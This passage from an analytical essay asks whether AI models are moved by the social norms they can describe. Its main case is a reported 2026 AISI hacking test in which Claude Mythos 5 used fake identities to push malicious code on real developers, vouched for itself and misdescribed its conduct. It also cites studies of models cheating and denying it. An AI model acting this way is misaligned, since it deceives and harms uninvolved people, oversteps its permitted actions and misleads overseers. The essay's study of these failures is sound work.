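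"Delve" later fell below its expected level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above theirs. The fall began around when a newer model became free to use and the public learned to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If people dropped the word partly out of embarrassment, that fits Collins's view that the community decides which new words to keep.

Opinions can shift too. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reviews several relevant experiments. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with a model set to favour one side of a debate changed both their arguments and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. People can in this way pick up habits that they did not share before and that the model got from uneven training text. But most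 of these experiments cover a single session, and Liapis and Panagopoulos note that they don't explain when such effects add up to a change in a whole community.

### Influence and membership

Something can change a community's background without being a member of the community, as the printing press did when it helped to standardize spelling. Members change the background too, but they are also subject to it, because others can correct them and expect them to do better next time. Liapis and Panagopoulos accordingly give a model's wording no authority of its own. It becomes a norm only if people and institutions adopt it, and they may reject it.

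A defender of membership can reply that this is true of any newcomer's wording. People's words, like Luke's "Peano", get part of their meaning from how their community uses them, as the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued. A model also follows the community's use, and developers retrain it when people object to what it writes. Membership may come in degrees, as Schutz's flexible types would allow. A system that kept track of its agreements with particular people would then be more of a member than today's chatbots.

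This is a reasonable case for a limited kind of membership, but it can't rest on how much a model knows. The heritage speakers in the taarof study gave the expected reply 60 percent of the time, and Llama 3 did so nearly 80 percent of the time after its training, though on a somewhat different selection of scenes. But the speakers also answer to their families, who may reproach one of them for years if she thanks the taxi driver and gets out without paying.

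## Are models moved by the norms they know?

An Iranian passenger who thanks the taxi driver and gets out without paying will probably feel ashamed as soon as she realizes what she has done, before anyone in her family hears about it. Habermas counts being moved in this way as part of the background, so someone who could describe every norm of her society but was moved by none of them would lack part of it. Models can predict fairly accurately how appropriate Americans will consider singing on a bus, but that doesn't settle whether the models are moved by the norms they report.

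The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". To understand a story about a man who betrays a friend and cannot forgive himself, a reader has to grasp what is at stake for him. Haugeland held that only someone who cares who she is can care about things like guilt or self-respect, and that only such a being can really read. If this implies that machines will be poor at discussing stories, it has turned out wrong, because current models can explain the man's guilt quite well. But their ability to explain guilt doesn't show that they mind whether they are guilty themselves.

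Nobody knows how to test a model for caring in Haugeland's sense. A functional reading leaves feeling aside and provides a test that models can fail. On this reading, a norm moves someone if it reliably governs what she does. Suppose a cashier gives a customer ten euros too much in change. If the customer notices and hands it back, even when she is short of money and the cashier would never have found out, the norm governs her conduct, whatever she feels. Haugeland would say that this leaves out the most important thing. Still, the functional reading keeps some of what he meant, because people who care about something tend to notice when it is threatened, without anyone reminding them.

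### The strategic actor's background

A person can possess the shared background without being cooperative. In Habermas's account, someone who turns to strategic action still has the lifeworld behind him, but in a neutralized form that no longer secures agreement between him and other people. While he treats them as objects to influence, he cannot reach an understanding with them as he could with someone he addresses as "you".

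A swindler who phones people and pretends to be from their bank knows that a calm voice is reassuring, that people feel rude hanging up on someone helpful, and that they will believe a colleague who confirms his story. He needs this knowledge at least as much as an honest bank clerk does. But he does not use it to reach an agreement that his victim could refuse for reasons, since she would refuse at once if she knew what he was doing.

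A model could therefore possess the entire background and still have aims that conflict with ours. Knowing more about what people take for granted would then make it better at deceiving them.

Habermas does not think a society could consist of swindlers. He argues that people can deal with each other strategically only within lifeworlds they have already built up by communicating, and that they turn to such dealings when communication fails. He is arguing against Thomas Hobbes and modern game theorists, who try to explain social order by starting from people who each pursue their own success. Laws regulate markets, he points out, and even wars take place against a background of norms. He adds that civil wars, and genocide even more, leave traces of moral distress. If he is right, a norm that people have neutralized may still affect them, and their distress is evidence of this. A model that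 violates a norm may or may not show comparable traces.

### A hacking exercise in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious case while testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a small network AISI had built for the test. In the worst run, it tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that a machine on the network downloaded software from a public project, and tried to get malicious code into that project. The project belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test.

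Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how the model emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. When an outside developer warned the maintainers that the model's code was malicious, the model created another false identity to vouch for it. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the model also complained to a maintainer that the warning was unfair. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer found a problem, the model called it an "honest mistake" and then tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The run ended only because the model reached its text limit.

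Much of this depended on norms people hold. A stranger's recommendation is persuasive because people generally expect one another to be sincere, and a complaint about unfairness works best on someone who wants to be fair. The model exploited both that expectation and the desire to be fair.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The company called this a serious alignment failure and said it had never seen this kind of manipulation of real people in an earlier incident or in its own tests. Before release, it had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

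AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. A mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended route, which Anthropic says made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and, according to The Record, asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". These conditions explain why the model could reach real people and why honest methods failed, but not why it went on to deceive anyone.

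AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. According to Cyber Daily, it said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers evidently took it for granted that the models would not manipulate people, just as someone who asks a locksmith to open a door doesn't tell him not to trick the neighbours. They did not realise they were relying on this expectation until a model violated it.

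### What the model answered and what it did

Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainers for characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas" during the run. If so, its actions don't show that it was indifferent to harming real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

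After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers also added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning, although they note that such an instruction would normally come from the developer or user. The explicit ban still had a large effect, since the model did not attack in the other 22 runs, whereas the information that a real person would suffer had none. This suggests that the model has learned to obey explicit bans, which is not the same as respecting the norm against harming people.

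Other models had a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises where the models could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it held back, how it explained this in its reasoning.

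| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
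| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties. On the functional reading, its clean record is therefore little evidence that a norm governed its conduct, and a more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

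Models do better in some other settings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case of four models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Two of the models often refused to do the work, which at least gives the other party an answer to dispute. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's finding that all five models it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. What a model says about a norm is thus a poor guide to whether it will follow that norm, and what it says about its own conduct may also be unreliable.

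### Weakness or absence

People also fail to act on norms they hold. In a 1973 experiment reported in "From Jerusalem to Jericho", the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan, the parable about stopping to help an injured stranger, but they were not significantly more likely to help.

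Few people would conclude that the hurried students had no norm about helping. Darley and Batson thought that some of them had not seen the situation as calling for a moral decision, because they were focused on getting to the talk. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived agitated. So a gap between what someone says and what she does cannot by itself show whether a norm is weak or missing. If it is weak, a reminder at the right moment should sometimes change what she does.

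Anthropic's experiments suggest that a reminder can change what Mythos 5 does. The company replayed the incident many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the incident. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. The reminder could not have made that difference if the norm against harming people had no influence on the model. The model may often have resembled the students who did not see that there was a decision to make. In AISI's replication, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

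Later in the attack, a reminder had very little effect. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5 percent when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up. This may also explain why AISI's additions had no effect, since AISI began its replays when the model was about to submit the malicious code. People also find it easier not to start something than to stop halfway, but a person who carried on 95 percent of the time after learning that her victims were real would have a very weak norm against harming them.

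The model's excuses are harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that he was not. In 12 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although it was released that year. In 17 percent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider. Here the model stated the norm correctly, but instead of changing its conduct, it assumed that the testers were following the norm and inferred that its victim could not be an outsider.

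Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". They point out that less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. In a person, these excuses would suggest that the norm still had some influence, because someone indifferent would have less need to explain away the victim. They are weaker evidence in a model, because people's writing is full of excuses and a model could have learned to produce them without having any reluctance to overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusions let the model complete its task, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

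The behavior of models that stopped gives more support to the view that the norm was missing. In AISI's replication, models that did not continue the attack typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer. A student who realized halfway down the street that the man in the doorway might be ill could go back, or at least tell someone. Similarly, a model that had understood the danger to the maintainer could have withdrawn the code or warned him. The models may have treated any further contact with him as forbidden. Researchers could test this by giving a model an easy and clearly permitted way to warn the victim, without suggesting that the model do so.

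The results for Mythos 5 fit a weak norm better than a missing one. The model could recognize the harm and sometimes held back because of it, but it often failed to consider the harm, and once an attack was under way it almost always put the task first. These results bear only on the functional reading, because none of the experiments could show whether the model minded the harm.

### What post-training adds

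Newer Claude models behaved much better in Anthropic's replays, where Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved better because they suspected a test. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack.

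This is a serious difficulty for the functional reading, which requires a norm to govern conduct even when nobody is watching. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras has little respect for the limit. If he suspected cameras everywhere, he would always obey it, and we could not tell from his record how he would drive without that suspicion. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, since it may do things to people it believes are simulated that it would not do to people it believes are real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

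Good conduct does not count for less because training produced it. Children learn norms partly through praise and scolding. A boy may at first share his sweets only because his father is looking, and years later do it without thinking. The important question is whether the conduct extends to situations unlike those in which he learned it. The experiments with insecure code showed that post-training can spread bad conduct this broadly, and it might spread good conduct in the same way.

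Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt that models are moved by the norms they know. Its training taught it to answer direct questions correctly, but it behaved much less reliably during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may not have carried over equally well to both. Some post-training may even work against the norm. If a check scores only whether the model completed the task, it rewards success achieved by deceiving someone as highly as honest success.

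Better behaviour in replays of the same incident can't show whether a norm now influences the model more generally. All of this evidence also comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the model is assigned to break into systems and only has to keep to the right targets. A better test would use a long task of another kind, such as negotiating with a supplier who is about to make a costly mistake about the terms. Nobody would mention honesty, keeping quiet would help the model succeed, and nothing would suggest that it was being tested. Researchers could then see whether the model corrected the mistake, and whether it did so before the supplier signed.
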